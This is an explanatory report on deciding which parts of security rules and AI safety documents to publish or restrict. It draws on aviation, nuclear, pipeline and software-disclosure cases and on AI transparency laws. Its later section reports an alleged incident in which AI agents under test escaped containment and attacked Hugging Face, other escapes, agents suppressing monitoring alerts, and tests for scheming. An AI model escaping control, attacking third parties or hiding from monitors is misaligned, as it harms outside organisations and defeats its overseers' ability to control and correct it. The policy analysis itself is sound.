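ICAO's *Annex 17 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022) contains the standards and recommended practices governments use to protect civil aviation from attack. Anyone can buy it, but ICAO or a national security authority may have to approve each sale of its restricted companion, the *Aviation Security Manual*. According to ICAO's *Guidance Material*, advice on urgent subjects usually goes into a later edition of the manual.

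International Airport Review's *ICAO's evolving framework on aviation security* explains that the published standards are designed around local risk, so countries adopt different measures. Since the manual is only advice, ICAO keeps no binding rule secret by restricting it. A government could still create a secret rule by copying a passage from the manual into an unpublished order, and it would then face all the objections to secret law.

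| | Published part | Restricted part | Who holds the restricted part | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU airports | Regulation 2015/1998 | Decision C(2015) 8005 | Governments of the member states, and those who need it to carry out the measures | Yes, it binds the governments |
| American nuclear plants | Design basis threat rule | Adversary characteristics documents | Cleared people with a need to know, mainly at the NRC and the plants | Officially no, but the NRC judges plants' plans |
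| International aviation | Annex 17 | *Aviation Security Manual* | Authorized entities and individuals | No |

### A port instruction, line by line

The port in this example is invented, and so are its problems. Its security authority fears that someone will bring a weapon aboard a car ferry, and it drafts six lines:

1. From March 1, every terminal that loads cars onto ferries must search enough of them to deter anyone from carrying a weapon aboard.
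2. Drivers must open the trunk and any roof box when staff ask. A driver who refuses may not board.
3. Terminals must search at least 8 cars in every 100, and at least 20 when the port raises its alert level.
4. Until contractors replace the broken camera at lane 4 of the north terminal, a guard must stand there whenever the lane is open.
5. Twice a year, inspectors will send a car through each terminal with a dummy weapon under the spare wheel. A terminal that misses it must retrain its staff.
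6. The authority may fine a terminal that breaks these rules. Terminals and drivers may appeal to the harbor tribunal within 30 days.

| Line | Publish | Restrict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of it | Nothing | Terminals must know that the rule covers them. Anyone waiting to board can see that staff search cars. |
| 2 | All of it | Nothing | Drivers have to obey it. |
| 3 | The fact that a minimum exists and rises with the alert level | Both figures | A smuggler could use them to calculate the odds and choose a day. |
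| 4 | Nothing | All of it | It describes a weakness that nobody has repaired yet. |
| 5 | The fact that inspectors run unannounced tests, the duty to retrain, and the combined results of all terminals | The timing and the hiding place | Staff who knew the hiding place would look there and nowhere else. |
| 6 | All of it | Nothing | People can't use an appeal they have never heard of. |

Each restricted line should go only to the readers who need it. Every terminal needs the search rates, only the north terminal needs to know about its camera, and only the inspectors should know where they hide the dummy weapon. A single annex would reveal the camera problem to terminals that can do nothing about it and would spoil the dummy weapon test. The published version should also tell terminals that a restricted annex exists and whom to ask for it, which the draft does not do.

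Line 3 is the least certain. Anyone can sit near the ramp and count searches. If staff search 8% of cars at random, someone who watches 200 cars will usually estimate a rate between 4% and 12%, which is close enough for planning an attack. Keeping the figure secret therefore protects little if terminals search at a constant rate. Terminals would gain more by varying the rate unpredictably above a minimum, which the authority could then publish. Publishing the minimum would help an attacker slightly, but it would let passengers ask whether 8 cars in 100 is enough. An official's wish to avoid that debate is not a security reason for withholding the figure.

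### How splits fail

**The public part can reveal the hidden part by what it omits.** If the port published a list of guard posts at lanes 1, 2, 3 and 5 of the north terminal, readers would wonder about lane 4. The EU regulation has a mild form of this problem. Its rules on identity cards mention the unpublished decision but its rules on vehicle passes do not, so a reader can guess that the rules on passes are complete. Another sentence shows that there are unpublished exemptions from the access rules. The Commission could have avoided giving these clues by saying only that the decision may add to any of the rules. But the specific references help airports find the provisions that apply to them and let outsiders see how much the Commission has withheld, so they are probably worth the little they reveal.

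The NRC reveals less. Its published descriptions of an attack to sabotage a plant and an attack to steal nuclear material impose the same legal requirements. The restricted documents for the two attacks differ, but the NRC does not disclose how. An author can look for clues to restricted details in public text by repeating the gap-filling check for redacted text, using either an AI model or a knowledgeable colleague who has not seen the annex. This also works for a redacted system card.

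**A duty on outsiders can end up in the annex.** This happens easily when an author sorts whole paragraphs instead of sentences. In the port's draft, the drivers' duty to open the trunk sits next to the search rates, and a hurried official might restrict both. The EU regulation makes access to secure areas, and the identity cards staff carry there, subject to the unpublished decision. If that decision required something of the workers, such as an extra document, they might first learn of it at the gate. The reasoning in Heinrich suggests that a court would not enforce such a duty against them, but only a lawsuit would settle the question. An author can catch the mistake by asking whom each restricted line binds, not only whom the whole instruction binds.

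A published duty can stop matching the restricted detail. In April 2003 the NRC issued restricted orders that required plants to prepare for a stronger attack than its published rule described. Public Citizen and the Californian group sued, arguing that the NRC had in effect changed the rule without the proper procedure. According to Public Citizen, the case ended when the NRC agreed to hold a public rulemaking. The new rule took effect in April 2007, so for four years anyone who relied on the published text had an outdated idea of what plants were doing.

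The EU's texts became hard to follow because the Commission amended its previous airport regulation 20 times in about five years and also kept amending the unpublished decision that went with it. The Commission replaced both texts with consolidated versions in 2015, according to its report posted on IPEX, a site where European parliaments exchange documents. Matching version numbers would show readers whether the two parts still correspond. If only the annex changes, the author can still announce the date and subject of the change.

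**Readers may be unable to tell whether the annex is strict.** This is the most serious failure, because a weak annex and a strict one can have the same published part. Several people asked the NRC to make plants prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The NRC disagreed. It noted that one government report had counted four separate hijackings while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams, and said it had weighed this in a larger statistical analysis, but it did not disclose the number it had chosen. The NRC also said that it is not allowed to consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, but that the cost of different ways of complying may influence the restricted documents. Outsiders therefore can't check the documents that cost is allowed to influence.

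The same difficulty arises when an agency publishes a conclusion and restricts the figures behind it. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC*, a later case about the Diablo Canyon plant in California, the NRC estimated that even a severe attack would probably expose the nearest resident to well under 5 rem of radiation, the annual legal limit for American nuclear workers. It refused to publish the attack scenarios or the amounts of radioactive material it assumed would escape. The estimate may well be right, but nobody outside the NRC could repeat the calculation. Judge Thomas had raised a similar problem in 2009, when the NRC claimed that its studies of particular plants confirmed that a plane crash was unlikely to release dangerous radioactivity. He pointed out that the studies in the court's record all contradicted this.

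Outsiders have been able to form some opinion of American nuclear plants' defenses because published rules require at least ten armed responders at each plant and because the NRC has run mock attacks to test the guards since 1991. Both the minimum and the NRC-run attacks may soon end. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the commissioners decided in April 2026 that by 2028 plant owners would lead the mock attacks while the NRC observed. In June, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed to remove the minimum of ten and let each owner set the number. It would also drop fixed requirements for lighting and for 40 hours of on-the-job training, and cut tactical drills from four a year to two. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated in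 September, gives January 12, 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

The NRC argues that modern sensors can outperform guards watching a lit fence, that some new reactors may need fewer guards, and that plants would still have to defeat the same kind of attack. None of these reasons concerns secrecy. Existing plants could keep their present arrangements. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, see the proposal as a way to save money. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman objected in particular that owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely on the local police. The proposal allows this only with the NRC's prior approval. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also changes drug testing and other rules, would save the industry between $557 million and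 $1.01 billion over 30 years.

Either side could be right about a particular plant, but outsiders will find it harder to tell which if the proposal takes effect. Owners record their security arrangements in plans that the public can't read, so removing the published minimum would hide an important fact, the smallest number of responders a plant must have. Publishing the minimum probably gives attackers little help, since it doesn't reveal how many responders a plant actually has. If ten is too many for a small new reactor, the NRC could publish a lower minimum for that type.

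An author who cannot publish a minimum can publish test results. In the port example, the authority could report that inspectors got a dummy weapon past staff in 3 of 24 tests without naming the terminals that failed. Someone independent of both the authority and the terminals should run the tests and be able to read the whole annex. New Jersey and Illinois officials could do something similar for nuclear plants, because they have seen the NRC's draft documents and do not own the reactors. They could not tell the public how many attackers the NRC expects, but they could say whether they thought the number was too low.

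## Setting a release date and preventing excessive secrecy

An author who restricts a passage should decide at the same time what will end the restriction. In the invented ferry port, the order to post a guard at lane 4 is sensitive only until contractors replace the broken camera. After that, the order would not help anyone get a weapon aboard. But if the restriction continued, staff would still have to lock the order away, and passengers could not find out how long the lane had gone without a working camera.

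### Events that can end a restriction

Four events justify releasing a restricted text, or at least reconsidering the restriction: owners repair the fault, recipients comply with the instruction, the sensitive detail leaks, or a review date arrives.

A repair should count toward release only once nearly everyone affected has made it. Suppose owners have fixed 95% of the pumps in the earlier example. Publishing the method then carries about a twentieth of the original risk if misusers cannot tell which pumps still have the fault. But if they can tell, perhaps from a serial number, the risk has hardly fallen, because they need only one pump.

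Owners can comply with an instruction long before a permanent repair, since the instruction may remove the danger by having them switch something off. An issuer that knows every recipient and requires each one to report can tell when all of them have complied.

A restriction can still be useful after a leak. If a few criminals have bought a document, most people who would misuse it still don't have it, and an agency that publishes it confirms that it is genuine. But owners who never received the document now know less than some of their potential attackers. The author should send it to them immediately, and publish it if the leak is spreading faster than private warnings can reach them.

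The review date covers cases in which none of this happens or nobody notices that it has. The restriction should lapse on that date unless an official gives a current reason to keep it. If the official is only permitted to reconsider the restriction, the text stays secret when the official does nothing.

### The oxygen generators

In 2011, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety in the United States, waited until airlines had complied with a restricted order before publishing it. The FAA had learned of a security weakness in the chemical generators that supply oxygen masks in aircraft lavatories. On February 10, it ordered airlines to empty or remove the generators within 21 days. Airlines had finished the work across the American fleet by March 4, according to the FAA's *Lavatory Oxygen Installation Requirements Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2011). The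 FAA published the order on March 8, 26 days after issuing it. AVweb's *Secret AD Disables Lavatory Oxygen* reported that the order covered about 6,000 aircraft and that every recipient had confirmed compliance before it became public.

The published version, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Various Transport Category Airplanes Equipped With Chemical Oxygen Generators* (2011), omitted only a procedure for briefing flight crews, which had applied for 30 days. It also extended the order to anyone who had not received the February notice and invited comments until April 22.

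The FAA's order described the problem only as a hazard that "could jeopardize flight safety", but a companion rule from the same day, *Lavatory Oxygen Systems* (2011), used the words "security vulnerability". Journalists soon speculated that the FAA was worried about terrorists. Their guess did little harm in the United States because the affected airliners there no longer had usable generators in their lavatories. The timing therefore protected passengers better than the vague wording did.

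The timing was less safe for passengers on aircraft the order did not cover. The order applied to American airlines and to larger American-registered airliners flown by foreign carriers, and the FAA promised to monitor what other countries' regulators did about the rest. Some foreign airlines may still have had working generators when the FAA publicized them. Before publishing, an agency should ask its foreign counterparts whether their airlines have finished.

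Because of the secrecy, passengers also used lavatories for up to 26 days without knowing that they might have no working oxygen mask there. The FAA considered the danger very small. An advisory committee had found 2,800 occasions in 40 years when aircraft needed supplemental oxygen, and no deaths from the lack of it. Assuming that someone occupies the lavatory half the time, the FAA estimated that a person inside would need oxygen about five times in every billion flight hours. The FAA excluded pressurization system failures, which caused most of the 2,800 cases, because they tend to develop more slowly or be detected at lower altitudes.

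Keeping silent for 26 days about so small a risk was defensible, especially as crews knew to check the lavatories. Keeping silent for the two to four years that the FAA expected to need to restore the oxygen would have been much harder to defend. Publishing early also let the FAA take its next steps in public. It proposed a replacement for the emergency order in February 2012 and adopted one that June (FAA, 2012).

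### The pipeline directives

The restriction on TSA's pipeline directive ended for a different reason. In May 2021, criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline Company's computers with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Colonial shut down its pipeline, and parts of the East Coast ran short of gasoline. TSA, which had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines, issued two directives. The first, which the government published, required about 100 operators to report cyber incidents, appoint a coordinator and assess their own defenses. The second, issued on July 19, required protective measures. A government spokesperson said only people with a need to know would receive it, according to Nextgov's *TSA's New Cybersecurity Rules for Pipelines to Be Kept on Need-to-Know Basis* (2021).

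Operators struggled with the second directive. Seven trade associations complained in a letter posted by GPA Midstream (2021) that TSA still had not answered technical questions a month after issuing the directive. They wrote that some operators were "guessing" which office networks, such as those for finance and personnel, it covered. The government had also not shown most of the companies the intelligence behind the deadlines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022), TSA received more than 380 requests to use alternative measures, nearly four per operator. TSA said, however, that no operator had reported a disruption caused by the directive.

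In December 2021 TSA eased the time limits for installing security updates but kept the text restricted. Earlier that month it had published two cybersecurity directives for railroads. The head of TSA had exempted both from the usual SSI restriction in the interest of public safety, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2022).

TSA rewrote the pipeline directive in July 2022 and put it on its website. The new version replaced the prescribed measures with four outcomes (TSA, 2022). Operators had to separate their office computers from the systems that run the pipeline, so that either could keep working if an attacker got into the other. They also had to keep unauthorized people out of critical systems, monitor those systems continuously, and install security updates promptly, starting with the greatest risks. Each operator had to write a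 plan for reaching these outcomes and get TSA to approve it.

| | July 2021 version | July 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| What it required | Prescribed protective measures | Four security outcomes |
| Who chose the methods | TSA, unless it approved an alternative | Each operator, with TSA's approval |
| Who could read the directive | Covered persons with a need to know | Anyone |
| Who could read the operators' plans | Covered persons with a need to know | Covered persons with a need to know |

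TSA said the danger had "evolved and intensified" since the Colonial attack. The agency could publish anyway because it had taken the specific measures out of the text and left them to the operators' plans, which remain SSI. Rewriting a document can thus end a restriction even when none of the other events has occurred, and an author can start the rewrite on the day the restricted version goes out.

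Operators mainly gained the freedom to choose methods that suited their equipment. Pipeline & Gas Journal (2022) called the change a major improvement, and The Record's *TSA renews cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines* reports that a TSA official later acknowledged that operators' objections had led to it. Publication probably helped less, though operators could now discuss the requirements with any equipment maker without following the SSI handling rules. Publication did not end the confusion. After testing its paperwork with three companies, TSA (2026) found that operators often had to revise and resubmit their first plans several times between 2021 and 2023 because they misunderstood what TSA wanted. These accounts do not cover whether pipelines became harder to attack.

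Each version of the directive lasts about a year, but TSA keeps renewing it and was still using the series in January 2026. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023), the Transportation Security Oversight Board allowed TSA to extend the 2022 version if it changed only the date, documented the need and told the board. The expiry date ends the duty, but the text could remain SSI after the directive lapses, so an author needs to set a separate date for ending the secrecy.

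### Deadlines for publishing software flaws

Researchers who find a flaw in a program often report it privately to the maker and publish it after the maker has had time to repair it, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes such reports to software makers, has long used a default deadline of 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days under the policy it updated in July 2025. If the maker issues a fix in that time, the team normally publishes details 30 days after the fix, to give users time to install it. If there is no fix by the deadline, the team publishes anyway. The deadline is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using.

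Under the same policy, Project Zero announces the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. It withholds the technical details, much as the Coast Guard announces a directive but withholds its text.

The deadline puts pressure on software makers because the finder can publish without their consent. A restricted government order usually has no outsider who can do this. The agency that wrote the order decides when to release it, and the release might embarrass that agency. An agency should therefore set the release date when it issues the order, before it knows whether keeping to it will be convenient.

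These time limits don't transfer well to other fields. A port may need months to replace the controls on a crane, while the FAA needed only 21 days because airlines could empty the generators. The shorter limit for flaws under attack is a more useful model, because once somebody exploits a weakness, at least one attacker knows it, and secrecy mostly keeps it from the owners who could protect themselves. Officials nevertheless tend to guard a weakness more closely after it has been exploited.

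### Evidence that officials overuse the SSI label

Before 2006, SSI could stay secret indefinitely. In *Transportation Security Administration* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates agencies for Congress, reported that TSA had no criteria for applying the SSI label beyond the regulations themselves and no rule about which employees could apply it. TSA also did not track the documents that carried the label. An internal TSA memo described the process as often "ad-hoc, marked by confusion and disagreement", according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014).

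*Secret, but not classified* (Winegar, 2006) describes some effects of TSA's secrecy. At a public meeting in October 2003 about a report on air cargo, a TSA official interrupted whenever participants began to discuss the report's contents. That year prosecutors dropped theft charges against a baggage handler at Miami airport because TSA thought the trial might reveal sensitive security information (SSI). In another case, GAO investigators got bomb components past the checkpoints at all 21 airports they tested, and TSA restricted the entire report. The investigators' techniques deserved protection, but passengers and voters had a good claim to know that the checkpoints had failed.

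Since Congress changed the law in October 2006, anyone may request SSI that is three years old, and the Department of Homeland Security must release it unless it determines in writing that the information still needs protection or another law exempts it. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, the House had passed a stricter text that would have made SSI releasable automatically after three years, unless it belonged to a current directive or security plan or the department gave a "compelling reason" in writing. The final law required only a "rational reason", Winegar reported, and it applies only when somebody requests the information, which people rarely do for documents they have never heard of.

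A year later, GAO's *Transportation Security Administration's Processes for Designating and Releasing Sensitive Security Information* (2007) reported that TSA had met the new law's requirements and acted on all of GAO's 2005 recommendations. The agency had written examples for each category of SSI, begun training its staff and appointed coordinators in every program office. Its SSI office had received 490 requests to review records in 12 months, 62% from government bodies and 30% from members of the public using the Freedom of Information Act.

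That audit mostly checked whether TSA had the right procedures. The House committee later investigated how senior officials behaved, and its Republican chairman and senior Democrat jointly reported in 2014 that TSA had used the label to avoid releasing information. TSA leaders sometimes overruled the SSI office, both to withhold information and to release information the office wanted to protect. They repeatedly failed to give the written explanations the regulation required. The committee did find significant improvement after its investigation began. The department's inspector general also concluded that TSA was abusing its control of the label, according to POGO's *TSA Found to be Abusing Pseudo-Classification System (Again)*.

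Delay can keep a document from the public as effectively as a restricted label. In July 2011, TSA sent its airport security directors a memo about people who photograph or record checkpoints. A requester named Sai asked for the memo in March 2016, and TSA released it in May 2021, according to *Photographing and recording the TSA* (2021), a post on Papers, Please!, a site that campaigns against secret travel rules. Travelers who wanted to film a search could not read the memo for almost ten years.

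The audits and investigations show that officials misused the label, but not how often. Critics look for bad cases, and an agency that did not track its restricted documents could not provide the total needed to calculate the rate of misuse.

### Recording each restriction

An organization can prevent much of this by requiring one named official to make, record and defend each decision to restrict a document. At TSA in 2005, any employee could apply the label, and nobody was clearly responsible for the result. A more senior official should be able to overrule the first only after explaining why in writing, as the House committee recommended to the head of TSA.

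The reason should concern a single passage and state what a misuser would gain from it. The name of a category, such as "vulnerability assessment", is not enough. For the ferry port's restricted lines, the record could look like this:

| Restricted passage | Reason | Release event | Review no later than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard at lane 4 | It reveals a gap while the camera is broken | An inspector confirms that the new camera works | 60 days |
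| The search rates | A smuggler could calculate the odds and choose a day | The authority adopts clearly different rates | 1 year |
| The timing and hiding place in unannounced tests | Staff would prepare for that test | Inspectors stop using that method | 1 year |

If the camera is still broken after 60 days, the official has to explain both the repair delay and the continued secrecy. The authority would see from repeated renewals that nobody is fixing the fault. If the port raises its minimum search rate from 8 cars in every 100 to 9, releasing the old rate would nearly reveal the new one, so the official should wait for a larger change.

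An appeal, like a restricted rule, needs an independent reviewer who can read the full text. Both recipients and outsiders should be able to appeal, so the published version has to show where the author removed text and give a general reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Security Information and Transportation Security* included an oversight board among its options for Congress. The reviewer also needs a deadline, or an appeal can take as long as Sai's request. Automatically releasing a passage about an unrepaired lock after a missed deadline would be reckless. A safer penalty is to send the case to the head of the organization and announce publicly that it is late.

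The House committee also wanted agencies to track and report their use of such labels. Each year, an organization could report how many documents it restricts, how many are past their review date and how many it has released, without revealing their contents. An agency could make the count look better by combining several documents into one, so an independent auditor should also read a random sample. If 10 documents out of 50 turned out not to need restriction, the share among all restricted documents would probably be between 11% and 33%, enough to show that the label needs attention. An organization with only a few dozen restricted documents could have the auditor read them all.

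### Material that should stay restricted

No foreseeable event would make some details safe to release. The construction of a cockpit door stays useful to a hijacker for as long as airlines fly that aircraft, which may be decades. A working method for making a lethal virus may stay dangerous even longer, because nobody can fix the vulnerability. A three-year limit on secrecy would be arbitrary for either. Even the stricter House text of 2006 would have exempted current directives and security plans.

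The FAA gave two broader reasons when it tightened its rules on SSI in 1997. It argued that sophisticated criminals collect seemingly minor details to build a picture of the whole security program, and that attackers are more hesitant when they do not know which measures are in place. Both arguments give some reason to withhold the details of a defense, such as guards' schedules, but applied to whole documents they would justify almost any secrecy.

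The best argument for indefinite restriction is that an agency can release a document later but cannot recall one it has published. This is a good reason to wait when an official is unsure about a grave danger, but it will always be true, so an official who relies on it alone will never release anything. Anyone who postpones a release because of doubt should therefore write down what would settle the doubt, such as a count of the pumps that still have the fault, and who will find out.

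Material with no release event still needs a review, perhaps every five years, by an official who did not make the original decision. The reviewer should justify any further withholding in writing rather than just sign off on the old reason, which may no longer apply. For example, airlines may have retired the aircraft, or a manufacturer may have printed the door's design in a sales brochure. If there is still good reason to withhold a passage, the organization can do so while publishing the passage's general subject and the date of the last review.

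## Deciding what an AI developer's safety documents should disclose

Unlike the Coast Guard's crane directives, which cover other companies' equipment, a system card describes its developer's own product. The person who decides what to leave out therefore works for the company that the missing passage might embarrass. California, New York and the European Union have begun to regulate such decisions, but their rules set only a minimum, and a developer that meets it still has to judge most passages without help from the law.

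### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The act concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, an incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

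The strictest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including their affiliates. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it sets risk thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes this information satisfies the reporting requirement.

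A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the complete version for five years. Under that qualification, a developer can argue that an explanation would itself reveal too much. However, a general description, such as "the wording of prompts that get past our safeguards", will almost always be safe to publish.

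A larger gap in the redaction rule is that the act requires only summaries, so a developer can leave out an awkward finding by writing a shorter summary. On a plain reading, this omission is not a redaction, so the developer does not have to mark it. The act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits how much a developer can hide this way, but it does not require a list of what the summary leaves out. An author who wants readers to trust the document should mark significant omissions anyway.

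The act also excludes a model's output from catastrophic risk if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion could repeat the mistake in the FGDC's procedure for maps, which treated availability as a yes-or-no question. A model that gathers scattered facts into clear instructions may give a novice real uplift even though each fact was already public, so a developer should test for that before relying on the exclusion.

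Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports, and only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report of anonymized, combined incident information. In effect, California's public disclosures cover released models, and the restricted ones cover most of what happens before release.

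### New York, Europe and a possible federal override

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed extensive amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act closely follows California's law. The rule on redactions is nearly the same. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the developer must explain them and keep the complete text for five years. A developer can therefore write one system card for both states. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services will share enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to Davis Polk,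 another law firm.

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties, and a voluntary code describes how to meet them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for only the few companies with the most advanced models, and a transparency chapter for all providers of general-purpose models. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the transparency chapter requires a company that signs the code to give its current documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Businesses that build products on the model must receive the documentation meant for them within 14 days. The code only recommends publishing documentation for everyone else. The company must keep the documentation for at least ten years after the model's release, twice as long as California requires for redacted passages.

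SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reported that the AI Office could enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. A company that ignores the code must still meet the AI Act's requirements, much as a port that ignored the Coast Guard's 2020 circular still had to assess its computer systems.

A federal law could override the state acts, and SB 53 gives way to any that does. None had by late November 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from creating new duties for AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports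 that one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline on November 19 under which more protective state laws would survive. The revised text was not yet public (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A developer that stopped following the state laws because it expected an override would be taking a considerable risk.

### When a developer's own framework binds it

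SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published. If the developer breaks it, only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For example, if a large developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons and then releases one without that test, the state can now sue, whereas before 2026 critics could only complain. A smaller company that publishes a framework voluntarily does not face this penalty.

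The penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a company that says it "may consider" a test can hardly break its word. The act lets a company weaken its framework, but requires it to publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to let a company drop a safeguard, release a model without it, and explain the change up to 30 days later. A developer should publish the change before acting on it, so that outsiders can object while they might still influence the decision.

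States may also be able to enforce safety assurances through general laws. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents the company was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it tested such models under strict control, and that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. The state relies on its unfair competition law and the doctrine of public nuisance. It wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, as well as court-ordered changes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

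OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. If the state wins, developers will have to treat every public statement about safety, including blog posts and interviews, as carefully as the framework itself.

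The attack did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty. All but one of the act's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, and only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend the act to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for attacks on other organizations. It also notes that OpenAI had once opposed the act and was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to it.

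### What developers publish in practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators of how safely they develop and release their models. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected published documents and survey answers until June 3, 2026. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas against absolute standards, so a company could not earn a good grade just by doing better than its rivals.

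| Company | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| xAI | D− | D | D |

The Index's risk-assessment grade covers tests for dangerous abilities, trials of how much a model helps people, and testing by outsiders. The Index credited OpenAI with the broadest range of tests and varied use of outside testers. It praised Anthropic's tests of whether models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers, especially its efforts to draw out a model's full abilities. It found large gaps in xAI's tests, including no data on AI research and development. An omission like this is harder to interpret than a marked redaction, because readers can't tell whether the company withheld a result or never ran the test.

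Some published results are informative without helping attackers much. The Index cites figures for Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50 per run. Governments and software companies can use these figures to decide how quickly to act. The totals do not identify any flaw, but criminals can learn from them that such a tool is possible, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Defenders could not have prepared without learning the same thing.

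Developers publish less precise information about their decisions. The Index recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. It also found that all four had weakened or dropped promises to pause development as their models approached dangerous limits, and that some made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Reviewers could notice these changes because the companies had published frameworks that could be compared with earlier versions. The Index found no full published framework from Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai.

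None of the 37 indicators is specifically about whether a company marks what it leaves out or gives a reason, so a company that marks every omission could still score badly. The information-sharing grade covers useful matters such as incident reporting, but also whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement about superintelligence in October 2025. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute published only averages of their grades, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The Index is a reasonable guide to which companies publish more, but a weak one to whether their omissions are justified.

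Its evidence also predates the Hugging Face attack, which tested how developers disclose embarrassing events. Constantin reports that OpenAI announced the attack itself and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI later reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. These disclosures count against the view that companies publish only flattering material. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents during testing, and that it refused to give detailed information about all of them. The count is OpenAI's own, and the state has not confirmed that each case involved an attack. An outsider who had read every system card might not have known the number, because the cases arose in testing and system cards describe models at release.

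### An invented system card, line by line

The developer, model and results in this example are invented. The developer's draft chapter on biological weapons has nine parts and mentions a classifier, a separate program that rates how dangerous each request is and blocks those rated too high.

| Part of the draft | Decision | What the published card contains | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk category:** whether the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon | Public | All of it | Readers cannot judge a test without knowing which danger it measures. |
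| **Test design:** 200 questions on five topics, one attempt at each, with safeguards switched off | Public | All of it except the names of the topics | Outsiders can notice a test that is too easy or too short. |
| **Aggregate score:** 104 correct answers, or 52% | Public | The score, with the highest and lowest topic scores | It is the main result, and a total gives a misuser no method. |
| **Expert comparison:** 20 biologists averaged 55% on the same questions | Public | Their number, training and working conditions, without names | A score of 52% means little without something to compare it with. |
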